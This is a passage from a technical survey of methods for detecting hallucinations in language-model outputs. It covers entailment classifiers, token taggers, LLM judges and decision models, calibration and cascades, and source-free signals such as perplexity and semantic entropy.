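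A checker can estimate a model's average score accurately and still misjudge individual claims. One of FActScore's checkers combined a small Llama model with a second test, and its estimates for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were within 1.4 points of the human scores. ChatGPT as a checker judged single claims better, but its estimates were further off because most of its errors were accepting unsupported claims, while the other checker's errors partly cancelled out. This cancelling is fine for ranking models but does not help a user who wants to know whether one sentence is supported. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, keeps the same two steps of extracting and checking claims, along with the assumptions that support is never debatable, that all claims matter equally and that the source never conflicts with itself.

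The designer of a detector also has to choose how much of a source to give the classifier at once. If the passage is only "Council member Hsu voted against it", nothing in the input shows what "it" refers to. Adding the neighboring sentences solves that, but a very long passage creates a different problem.

### Why one score for a whole document can hide an error

Laban and colleagues gave a classifier a four-sentence document as the premise and its three-sentence summary as the hypothesis. The summary's third sentence was unsupported, but the classifier returned an entailment probability of 0.91. They then scored every pair of sentences separately:

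| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The last row keeps the strongest support for each summary sentence, and the error is in the third sentence, which scores only 0.04. SummaC-ZS, the simpler version of the detector, averages that row, which gives 0.67 here and would give 0.985 without the third sentence. The other version, SummaC-Conv, learns from the full spread of scores in each column instead of only the highest.

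The whole-document score fails partly because entailment classifiers are trained mostly on pairs of single sentences, which look very different from a page of news paired with a paragraph of summary. One probability also has to cover every claim in the paragraph. For a classifier trained only on MNLI, scoring sentence by sentence raised SummaC-ZS's balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. But when Laban and colleagues used a classifier also trained on a second dataset, VitaminC, SummaC-ZS scored 72.1% with both whole-document and sentence-by-sentence scoring.

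Newer systems still have this problem. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) compares a checker, which asks up to three models questions about each part of a claim, with one of those models reading the whole text once. Of 57 unsupported news summaries of several sentences, the checker caught 33 and the single model caught 21. The checker was right on 15 summaries that the single model got wrong. An error analysis, done by AI agents and not checked by a person, attributed eight of these to the checker reading one sentence at a time. A third model, a stronger general-purpose one, did almost as well as the checker when it read the whole text, with 75.0% balanced accuracy against 77.1% on a sample of this dataset.

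### Training on invented errors

Ordinary entailment data contains few examples of the mistakes that language models make, and human labels are expensive, so some developers create the examples themselves.

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) altered sentences from news articles using simple rules, which replaced a name with another from the same article, changed numbers, swapped pronouns or added "not". They also translated sentences into another language and back to produce paraphrases that should still count as correct. FactCC, the classifier trained on these sentences, compares one summary sentence with the entire article. On 503 hand-labelled examples, its balanced accuracy was 74%, compared with 52% for the same kind of model trained on MNLI.

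Rules like these teach a classifier to detect errors like the ones they produce. When Laban and colleagues tested FactCC on six datasets, it had 75.9% balanced accuracy on the one from its own paper but averaged 62.8% across all six. SummaC-Conv averaged 74.4%.

MiniCheck uses GPT-4 to write harder examples. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 invents two sentences that support the fact only when combined. For the claim that Hsu opposed the light-rail money, they could be "The council voted on the light-rail money on Tuesday" and "Hsu cast the only vote against Tuesday's measure". GPT-4 then writes one document that includes both sentences and supports the claim, and another that omits one sentence and probably doesn't support it. GPT-4 also checks for cases where the second document still supports the fact, and these are removed. The two documents are nearly alike, so word overlap is little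 help in telling them apart.

A second procedure starts from real documents, deletes one sentence at a time and has GPT-4 label which facts the remaining text still supports. Together the two procedures produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset, and trained a model with 770 million parameters on all of them.

They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a suite that combined ten human-labelled datasets and has since gained an eleventh, RAGTruth. Each example has a document, a claim and a label for whether the document supports the claim, so the suite measures faithfulness. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* recommends trying a separate threshold for each dataset in practice, although the public ranking does not allow this. The table compares systems on the ten original datasets. The averages for the 2026 systems omit RAGTruth, so they are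 slightly below the published averages.

| System | Year | Average balanced accuracy | Long news summaries | Wikipedia claims | Expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 2021 | 67.9% | 51.1% | 62.8% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 75.3% | 66.7% | 80.4% | 59.2% |
| MiniCheck | 2024 | 74.7% | 69.9% | 72.2% | 59.0% |
| Clef | 2026 | 78.2% | 67.3% | 85.8% | 59.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 78.4% | 67.6% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
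| GauntletScore | 2026 | 78.7% | 76.5% | 81.9% | 60.0% |

MiniCheck almost matched GPT-4, and checking the test set of about 13,000 claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Its successors include Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which led the ranking in 2024, and FactCG. *InFi-Check* (2026) trains models with about 8 billion parameters on labels that distinguish types of error. By November 2026, however, decision models such as Clef and nimble-v4-max held the top five published places.

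The top systems' scores are too close to justify choosing one over another. GauntletScore averaged 79.51% across all eleven datasets and nimble-v4-max averaged 79.45%, while GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval was about two points wide. Hobbs and Hinson also sell GauntletScore, although they stopped changing it before its only run on the test set and published all its verdicts.

GauntletScore caught 77.2% of unsupported claims, while one of its component models used alone caught 66.6%. But GauntletScore accepted only 81.9% of supported claims, compared with 89.1% for the single model. It fell furthest behind on the Wikipedia claims, where it accepted 71% of supported claims and the single model accepted 88%. In a sample of these errors, many came from rejecting a fair paraphrase or a claim with one trivial detail missing. Checking details more closely catches more unsupported claims,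 but it also makes a detector more likely to reject supported ones.

A small classifier can also judge a whole answer at once. Yamada and Arase (2025), in *Light-Weight Hallucination Detection using Contrastive Learning for Conditional Text Generation*, trained one with 125 million parameters on answers from RAGTruth. Besides the usual labels, they used a loss that compares distances between embeddings:

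loss = max(0, α + d(source, faithful answer) − d(source, hallucinated answer))

The loss is zero only when the hallucinated answer is at least α further from the source than the faithful one is. Training therefore separates texts that ordinary embeddings place close together.

| Detector on RAGTruth | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on summaries only | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 59.8% | 83.1% | 69.5% | 41.4% | 0.03 |
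| GPT-4o, asked directly | 86.3% | 57.3% | 68.8% | 63.6% | 2.01 |
| FActScore, flagging any unsupported claim | 50.3% | 87.1% | 63.7% | 44.3% | 2.29 |

The small classifier and GPT-4o had similar overall F1 scores but made different errors. The classifier wrongly flagged far more sound answers, while GPT-4o missed far more hallucinated ones. Although the classifier, unlike GPT-4o, had trained on answers from the same collection, it was still much worse on news summaries. Yamada and Arase suggest that comparing a long article with a short summary in detail may be too hard for a model of that size.

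### Marking unsupported words

A tagger takes the source, the question and the answer together and labels each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer as supported or unsupported, so no splitting is needed. LettuceDetect, from the company KRLabs, uses this design. *Token-Level Truth*, from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, describes HaluGate, a system modelled on LettuceDetect.

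In vLLM's example of HaluGate, a database gives the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 meters, but the model answers that it was built in 1950 and is 500 meters tall. A first classifier decides whether the user's question calls for facts, so that the system skips requests for things like poems. The tagger then marks "1950" and "500 meters". Finally, an entailment classifier compares each marked phrase with the source. It labels a phrase as serious if the source contradicts it and as unverifiable if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, and it drops the flag if the source supports the phrase.

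The tagger alone had an F1 of only 59% on hallucinated content. It missed nearly half of the hallucinations, and about a third of its flags were wrong. The entailment stage can remove some of those false alarms, but it can't reduce the misses because it only checks words the tagger marked. vLLM reports no F1 for the combined stages. Developers who care most about misses could lower the tagger's threshold, which is 0.8 by default, and let the entailment stage remove more of the resulting false alarms.

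A tagger's score also depends on how people marked the test data. Belikova and Rykov show one prediction scoring from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, names or whole sentences, each with its usual metric.

The designs in this section differ mainly in where their training examples come from and how much text they check at a time.

| System | Training data | What it checks | Cost or speed |
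|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | Human-labelled sentence pairs | Each summary sentence against each source sentence | About 430 articles a minute on one GPU |
| FActScore | None for this task; a general language model does the checking | Each atomic claim against retrieved passages | Dozens of checks per biography |
| FactCC | News sentences altered by rules | Each summary sentence against the whole article | About 13,900 articles a minute on one GPU |
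| MiniCheck | Examples written by GPT-4, plus entailment pairs | Each sentence against a document | $0.24 for about 13,000 claims |
| HaluGate | Answers with a label for each token | Every token in the answer | Usually 76 milliseconds, without a GPU |

### Detectors that need no GPU

Large models normally run on GPUs, specialized processors that many developers and researchers don't have. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) compared detection methods on an ordinary laptop: ROUGE-L, two measures of embedding similarity, an entailment classifier with 184 million parameters, and an ensemble that takes a weighted average of the classifier's score and one of the similarity scores.

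The test data came from HaluEval, a collection in which ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers on request. For each of three tasks, Faujdar and Kadvani set thresholds and weights on 1,000 examples and tested the detectors on another 2,000, about half of them hallucinated. The table gives the AUROC.

| Detector | Question answering | Dialogue | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 |
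| Sentence similarity | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.528 |
| BERTScore | 0.821 | 0.637 | 0.469 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 |
| Ensemble | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 |

The ensemble scores well on question answering, but this result may not carry over to other data. The study treats *higher* similarity to the source as a sign of hallucination, because HaluEval's invented answers tend to overlap with the source more than the sound ones do. Outside this test set, copying from a source is usually a sign of faithfulness. Similarity has 60% of the ensemble's weight for question answering, so the detector could penalize answers elsewhere for quoting their sources accurately. The entailment classifier's own scores are a safer guide to performance on other data, though they are also based on synthetic errors.

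On question answering, the classifier wrongly flagged answers that were too short to check for entailment, such as "two", and it accepted fluent fabrications, such as a wrong founding city for the retailer Belk.

On summaries, every detector performed close to chance. BERTScore had an F1 of 65.8%, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Much of the classifier's failure came from the setup, which gave it only the first 800 characters of each source, when the median source had 3,458. Faujdar and Kadvani then varied the input and kept the classifier the same.

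| Input to the entailment classifier | AUROC on summaries |
|---|---|
| First 400 characters | 0.507 |
| First 800 characters | 0.567 |
| First 1,600 characters | 0.629 |
| First 3,200 characters | 0.577 |
| 800-character chunks, lowest sentence score | 0.633 |
| 800-character chunks, average sentence score | 0.683 |

Longer inputs helped only up to the length the developers had configured the model to handle. Comparing each summary sentence with every chunk, as SummaC does with source sentences, worked better but needed about twenty times as many classifier runs. At the laptop's measured speed of 3.9 runs a second, that takes roughly five seconds per summary, which is acceptable for checking a batch overnight but slow for a live chat.

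### Where claim checking breaks down

Splitting a source into chunks solves the problem of missing text, but it can separate facts that support a claim only when combined. For example, the claim "Hsu opposed spending $4.2 million on light rail" needs both the first and last sentences of the transit item to support it. If the detector takes the highest entailment score from any single sentence, neither sentence is enough, and a supported claim fails the check.

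Tang and colleagues give a harder example from an interview about airline delays. One speaker says that airlines blame weather and labor problems, and another accepts the weather excuse but not the labor one. A summary that says experts disagree with the airlines on both is wrong about the weather, but a checker can detect this error only by combining the speakers' statements. MiniCheck's training data covers such combinations within one document, but its benchmark does not test evidence spread over several documents.

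A claim can also be hard to check when the evidence against it is an omission from the source. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that their annotators had marked as unsupported. For seven of them, the annotators had to read a whole Wikipedia page to see that it didn't mention something it should have, such as a film in an actor's career. Three others were mislabeled, typically because the support was on a different page. A detector that retrieves only a few passages can't tell whether the source lacks a fact or the search missed it.

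GauntletScore includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source, much like the surface checks described earlier. On LLM-AggreFact, the rule correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. The test set has more supported claims than unsupported ones, so the rule rejected about 0.5% of each kind, for almost no net gain.

Claims that compare quantities are harder still, because the checker has to find two figures and reason about both. *QuanTemp* (2024) found that splitting numerical claims improved macro-F1 by 31.6%, but *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting lowered performance. The models in the later study already sampled several lines of reasoning about each claim, and the added sub-questions sometimes led them to irrelevant details. When the figures are available in a structured form, a conventional program may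 work better. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which checks financial claims by looking up company filings and passing the arithmetic to an exact solver. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems compared with it accepted between 6 and 92.

A classifier can misjudge negated claims even when the splitter keeps every "not". FactCC's rules create negation examples by adding or removing "not" after a verb such as "was". Those examples prepare a classifier for "Hsu did not vote for the plan" but not for "The plan passed without Hsu's support", which means the same thing without using "not".

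Detection has barely improved on specialist text. On ExpertQA, the dataset in the LLM-AggreFact table whose questions were written by specialists, GPT-4 had 59.2% balanced accuracy, and the best of the 2026 systems in the table has 60.4%. GauntletScore caught about 435 of the 731 unsupported claims in ExpertQA but also rejected about 1,170 of the 2,971 supported ones, so nearly three quarters of its flags were wrong. Some of the low accuracy may be due to disputed labels, since experts can disagree about what a passage supports. Whatever the cause, a good average on the full suite is little evidence that a detector will work on medical or legal answers.

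## Language models as judges, and models that return only a verdict

A general-purpose language model can check an answer without special training. A developer gives it the source, the answer and written instructions to look for anything in the answer that the source does not support. Researchers call a model used this way a *judge*. A judge can compare a whole answer with a whole source, so it needs no splitter, but it is slower and more expensive than a small entailment classifier. During 2026 several companies released decision models as a cheaper alternative to judges.

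### What a judge receives and returns

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes a typical set of instructions for a judge. The judge receives an article, a question and an answer, and writes out its reasoning step by step before giving a label. It must label the answer "hallucination" if any factual claim goes beyond what the article states or directly implies, and "no hallucination" otherwise. One unsupported claim is enough to flag the whole answer, so the instructions contain an aggregation rule as well as a criterion.

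Some developers also ask the judge to locate the error. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), each judge writes a short reason and copies the first unsupported phrase it finds, or writes "none". A program then flags the answer if the judge copied a phrase. For the transit answer, the phrase might be "voting in favor", which a person could check against the item in seconds.

A decision model receives much the same material but returns only probabilities. With the options "hallucinated" and "sound", it might return 0.96 and 0.04 for the transit answer (illustrative numbers). According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), the developer supplies the options with each request, whereas an entailment classifier always uses the labels from its training. Decision models are also fast because they run once per request, while a general-purpose model runs once for every token of its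 reply.

Developers usually get a probability from a general-purpose judge by asking it to write one, so the number is generated text like the rest of the reply. A decision model instead calculates a probability for every option directly, and its developers train it so that these probabilities match how often it is right.

Some services return a separate confidence score, which is easy to misread. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the formula for *jev*, a decision model from the company TypeSafe:

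c = (p_max − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Here p_max is the highest probability and K is the number of options. With two options, a probability of 0.9 becomes a confidence of 0.8. A developer who accepts only verdicts with confidence above 0.9 therefore requires a probability above 0.95.

Adding a third option such as "cannot tell" may not help much. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), most of the decision models correctly classified only 6–27% of the customer requests that matched none of the listed intents. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, classified 85% of them correctly.

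### Known faults of judges

A judge may score its own answers too highly. A hallucination detector would then miss more unsupported answers when the same model writes and checks the answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge tested ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did.

Such results are hard to interpret, because a judge that can't answer a difficult question may also accept another model's wrong answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts only how much more often a judge favors its own wrong answers than those of an equally capable model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task with no right answers and found that self-preference disappeared when the judge did not know who had made each selection. Telling the judge that a selection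 was its own raised the score, even when the label was false. In the medical study, however, revealing or hiding the model's identity changed the effect by only about 8%. Hiding authorship is an easy precaution, but using a different model as the judge is safer.

Verdicts can also change when a developer rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, even after allowing for how often each judge's verdict changed when the same prompt was repeated. In a smaller test of two judges on ten questions, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that an equivalent prompt reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

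A judge sometimes gives the same verdict even after the meaning of its criterion changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion for judging health-related answers without changing the answers, so every verdict should have reversed. Only 16.8% did for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for answers from Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers also checked them by hand. Other changes to a criterion have large effects. In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), allowing clinically reasonable inferences cut the average hallucination rate that a judge reported for medical notes from 35.2% to 9.1%.

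Decision models have similar weaknesses. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) found that an option's name can outweigh its written definition. The VON system avoids this by never showing the model the names. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that a single typo in the input can change a verdict that had a probability of 0.9999.

A judge's written explanation may not give the real reasons for its verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had judges rank pairs of summaries and explain their choices. One summary in each pair came from a language model and the other from older software that extracts sentences. The judges saw the pairs with no labels, with labels showing which system wrote each summary, with those labels swapped, or with an uninformative badge. The rankings and explanations shifted with the labels, even though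 the summaries stayed the same. The shift was much smaller when the judge had to write notes with quotations from the source and then score the summaries from those notes alone. Quotations also help with hallucination detection because a program can check whether the quoted words are in the source.

The last fault is that these judges are expensive and slow. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) paid about $12.18 per thousand verdicts from GPT-6 Astra, and the median verdict took 1.89 seconds. A thousand verdicts from *jev* cost $0.044, and the median took 0.15 seconds.

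### Five decision models against *gpt-6-sol*

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest test of decision models as hallucination detectors. They compared five decision models with the general-purpose *gpt-6-sol* on 9,852 items that came from six datasets and covered five types of error.

| Type of error | Datasets | Items | With the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction: a claim conflicts with known facts | FAVABench, HADTest | 1,621 | 344 |
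| Factual fabrication: a claim is invented, unverifiable or overstated | FAVABench, HADTest | 1,616 | 339 |
| Context inconsistency: the source contradicts or does not support a claim | RAGTruth | 2,675 | 943 |
| Logical inconsistency: a text contradicts itself | ContraDoc, ROSCOE | 1,646 | 538 |
| Instruction inconsistency: the answer breaks an explicit instruction | IF-RewardBench | 2,294 | 1,600 |

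Only the RAGTruth items come with a source, so only they test faithfulness. For the two factual types, the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. The last type falls largely outside the definition of hallucination used here, because an answer that contains spaces after the user has forbidden them breaks an instruction but may contain no false or unsupported claim.

All six models received the same text and the same definition of the error. *gpt-6-sol* had to return only a verdict and a probability, so the comparison does not show how well it could do if it wrote out its reasoning. The table gives balanced accuracy for each type, followed by the total cost and average delay.

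| | *jev* | *d1* | *clef* | *pplx* | *gpt-6-luna* | *gpt-6-sol* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 75.0% | 67.8% | 72.1% | 78.9% | 77.8% | 81.6% |
| Factual fabrication | 80.7% | 70.5% | 71.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% | 82.0% |
| Context inconsistency | 82.5% | 75.8% | 68.2% | 82.7% | 64.0% | 82.7% |
| Logical inconsistency | 69.0% | 58.5% | 61.3% | 73.3% | 67.0% | 77.1% |
| Instruction inconsistency | 61.8% | 62.5% | 64.5% | 71.1% | 54.2% | 78.9% |
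| Cost of all 9,852 verdicts | $0.54 | $0.41 | $2.59 | $0.21 | $1.04 | $30.80 |
| Seconds per verdict | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 2.10 |

*pplx*, from the company Perplexity, was the cheapest model, and it was the best decision model on four of the five types. It matched *gpt-6-sol* on context inconsistency for less than 1% of the cost. It was 3.9 points behind on logical inconsistency and 7.8 points behind on instruction inconsistency, perhaps because those tasks need several steps of reasoning.

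The factual scores depend heavily on where the errors came from. HADTest contains answers into which GPT-4o inserted one error, whereas FAVABench contains ordinary model answers in which people marked the errors. Balanced accuracy ranged from 73% to 95% on HADTest but only from 55% to 71% on FAVABench.

On RAGTruth, *pplx* and *gpt-6-sol* have opposite error patterns, as described in the first section. *jev* has nearly the same balanced accuracy as both, and its error rates are between theirs.

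| Judge on RAGTruth | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| *clef* | 60% | 3% |
| *d1* | 41% | 7% |
| *pplx* | 31.5% | 3.2% |
| *jev* | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| *gpt-6-sol* | 5.9% | 28.8% |
| *gpt-6-luna* | 2% | 70% |

The more useful pattern depends partly on how common hallucinations are. *gpt-6-luna* missed the fewest hallucinations, but only because it flagged most answers with hallucinations and most without.

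*pplx* mostly missed answers with little wrong in them. It caught 96% of the answers with three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one, while *gpt-6-sol* caught 91% of the single-error answers. Among answers in which annotators marked every error as subtle, *pplx* caught 42% and *gpt-6-sol* caught 78%.

Although the two tied on average, they differed in how well they checked answers from stronger models. On answers written by Llama 2 models, *pplx* had a balanced accuracy of 85% and *gpt-6-sol* 78%. On answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, *pplx* fell to 54%, barely better than guessing, while *gpt-6-sol* had 80%. The models that wrote these answers are all old now. If current models make errors more like GPT-4's than Llama 2's, *pplx* could perform much worse in use than its average suggests.

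### Measuring calibration

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often it is right. For example, about 90% of its verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 should be correct. Confidence here means the probability of the chosen label, so with two labels it lies between 0.5 and 1. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and is computed in three steps.

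1. Sort the verdicts into bins by confidence. Liu and colleagues used ten bins of equal width.
2. For each bin, find the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, ignoring the sign.
3. Average these differences, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the verdicts.

As a formula, with n verdicts in total and B_m the set of verdicts in bin m:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

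Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 of those (85%) are right. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.65, and 26 of those (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Liu and colleagues also subtracted accuracy from average confidence. All six models were overconfident. For *jev*, *pplx*, *clef* and *d1*, confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.04 to 0.12, and ECE ranged from 0.083 to 0.136. The gap was 0.18 for *gpt-6-luna* (ECE 0.187) and 0.16 for *gpt-6-sol* (ECE 0.157).

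A judge can have a low ECE even if its confidence is useless for finding errors. For example, a judge that is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.8 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong verdicts. Liu and colleagues tested how well confidence separates the two with another AUROC, the chance that a random correct verdict has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The decision models averaged between 0.67 and 0.73, so their confidence separated right from wrong verdicts only moderately.

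Many errors also came with high confidence. *gpt-6-sol* gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of its errors. The share of errors with such high confidence was 47% for *gpt-6-luna* and between 10% and 30% for the other decision models. It was lowest for *clef*, partly because *clef* gave such high confidence to only a quarter of its verdicts.

The dataset explained 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence, while the choice of model explained 15%. A confidence of 0.9 can therefore correspond to different accuracy on news summaries than on medical notes. *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* (2026) advises developers to measure the probabilities on their own task, and again after every version change.

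*Temperature scaling* can correct the probabilities using labeled examples. For two labels, it divides the logarithm of the odds by the number T that best fits those examples. Li and colleagues fitted T = 4.45 for *jev* on HaluEval, which turns a stated probability of 0.99 into 0.74. This improved the probabilities on new HaluEval answers, but the same procedure made them worse on two other tasks. Some HaluEval labels are wrong, so part of the correction may reflect those errors.

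### Voting, arbitration and cascades

If judges make different mistakes, combining them can improve the verdict. Liu and colleagues took the three best decision models for each type of error and combined them in three ways.

In *majority voting*, all three models judge every answer, and the label with at least two votes is chosen. Voting gained about one point of balanced accuracy over the best single model on the two factual types but lost accuracy on the other three, since two weak models can outvote a strong one. *Arbitration* calls two models first and the third only if they disagree. It gives the same verdicts as voting at about half the cost.

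A *confidence cascade* gives the strongest model more influence:

1. The strongest model judges every answer.
2. It keeps its most confident verdicts and passes a fixed share of the answers, those with the lowest confidence, to the second model.
3. The second model does the same, and the third model decides whatever is left.

Liu and colleagues tried shares from 0% to 50% at each of the first two steps. On context inconsistency, the best cascade used *pplx* to decide 80% of the answers and passed the rest to *jev*, never using the third model.

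They first chose the best of the 36 combinations of shares on the same items they used to score it, so some of its lead could be luck. They then repeated the test with cross-fitting, in which they split the items into five parts, chose the shares on four and scored the cascade on the fifth, repeating this until they had used each part for scoring.

| Type of error | Best single decision model | Cascade, shares chosen on the test items | Cascade, cross-fitted | *gpt-6-sol* |
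|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 78.9% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 81.6% |
| Factual fabrication | 82.7% | 84.6% | 84.4% | 82.0% |
| Context inconsistency | 82.7% | 84.6% | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Logical inconsistency | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Instruction inconsistency | 71.1% | 71.8% | 71.4% | 78.9% |

On the first three types, the cascade beat the best single model by 1.9 to 3.3 points before cross-fitting and by 1.6 to 2.8 points after it, and these gains remained statistically significant. Its lead over *gpt-6-sol* was no longer significant after cross-fitting, because the 95% confidence interval included zero for all three types. The evidence therefore supports a rough tie with *gpt-6-sol*, at 1–3% of its cost. Even the cross-fitted figures may be slightly optimistic, because Liu and colleagues used all the items to choose and order the models.

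A cascade can gain only on items that an earlier model gets wrong and a later one gets right. On RAGTruth, *pplx* and *gpt-6-sol* were both wrong on only 13% of the items that at least one of them got wrong. On logical inconsistency, where the cascade of decision models gained nothing, the share was 50%. The overlap can be much higher on other tasks. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had judges grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. On the errors that *jev* made most confidently, 96% of the general-purpose judges' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent, so adding such a judge raises the cost but rarely corrects these errors.

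### Judges compared with human experts

Judges score very well on some tests that supply the source text. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave language models full opinions from New York's highest court and 3,396 claims about them. The best models were 97% accurate, although they were worse at detecting unsupported claims than contradicted ones. A language model wrote the claims. Each label came from the instructions for writing that claim, and no lawyer confirmed it.

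Wrong labels can also hide differences between judges. On 240 short HaluEval answers with supplied evidence, *jev* made 30 errors and GPT-6 Astra made 32 according to the original labels. Li and colleagues then had a team member review the disputed answers without seeing the labels or verdicts. Against the corrected labels, *jev* made 10 errors and GPT-6 Astra made 4. Longer texts were much harder. On 400 summaries, *jev* and two general-purpose judges each agreed with only about 70% of the uncorrected labels.

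Specialists also disagree with model judges. In *Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026), clinicians compared all 1,878 sentences of 40 reference medical notes from a public dataset with transcripts of the consultations. They marked 44 sentences as hallucinated, without seeing the verdicts of the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro with detailed instructions. Against these labels, the judge had a recall of 0.86 but a precision of 0.21. These rates imply about 182 flags, of which only 38 were correct.

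A clinician then reviewed every disagreement and decided that many of the supposed false alarms were real errors. The number of sentences labelled as hallucinated rose from 44 to 102, and the judge's F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.72. The second score is probably too high, because the reviewer could see the judge's verdicts and did not recheck sentences that both the judge and the first clinician had passed.

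A second clinician also relabeled ten of the notes without seeing the judge's verdicts. Agreement with the first set of labels was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The second clinician marked more errors than the first, which suggests that the original precision of 0.21 was too low. Gupta and colleagues work for Suki AI, which sells software for writing such notes, but their data show how much a judge's score can change when only the labels differ.

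## Detecting errors when there is no source to check against

Judges and entailment classifiers compare an answer with evidence, but many answers come without any. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how council member Hsu voted on light rail, and the chatbot answers from its training alone. A detector could search for a news report, but the search may be slow or find nothing. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of error in the model that gave the answer. Some detectors use the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answer, some ask the question again and compare the answers, and others examine the model's internal activations. These detectors try to predict whether the answer is factually correct, since there is no source it could be faithful to.

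### The probability of the model's own words

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token before it picks one. *Perplexity* combines the probabilities of the T tokens it picked:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token))

Perplexity is 1 if every chosen token had a probability of 1, and 2 if every one had a probability of 0.5. Suppose the chatbot answers "Hsu voted in favor" and the four words had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.99 (invented numbers). The perplexity is about 1.24, which suggests confidence. But the answer depends on the word "in", where the main alternative was "against", and perplexity averages that word with three others that were in little doubt. In a longer answer, "in" would affect the average even less.

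Perplexity also mixes doubt about facts with doubt about wording. A model might put nearly all its probability on answers in which Hsu opposed the plan, but split it between "voted against", "opposed" and "rejected". Each phrase then looks improbable, although all three give the same answer.

Two other methods use the model to assess its own answer. *Self-evaluation* prompts the model to say whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of the reply "Correct" as the score. *Verbalized confidence* prompts the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, so it works even when a service doesn't provide token probabilities.

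None of these scores helps much if the model is confidently wrong. OpenAI argues that such errors persist partly because training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *HACK* (2025) found that 9–43% of models' errors on questions they had the knowledge to answer came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. Even confident answers can carry some signal of error. When *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested detectors only on answers with an average probability of at least 0.95, the spread of the remaining probability over other tokens still had an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral-7B and 0.732 for Qwen-8B.

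### Agreement among repeated answers

Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model has learned a fact well, its answers should agree, and if it is guessing, they should vary. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, uses this idea. One version works as follows:

1. Split the answer that the user would see into sentences.
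2. Sample several more answers to the same question.
3. Use an entailment classifier to find the probability that each new answer contradicts each sentence.
4. Average these probabilities for each sentence, and give the whole answer the highest average.

The new answers stand in for a source. A sentence that none of them mentions can pass, because silence is not contradiction.

*Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes three steps: sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if an entailment classifier finds that each entails the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

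H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the groups. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

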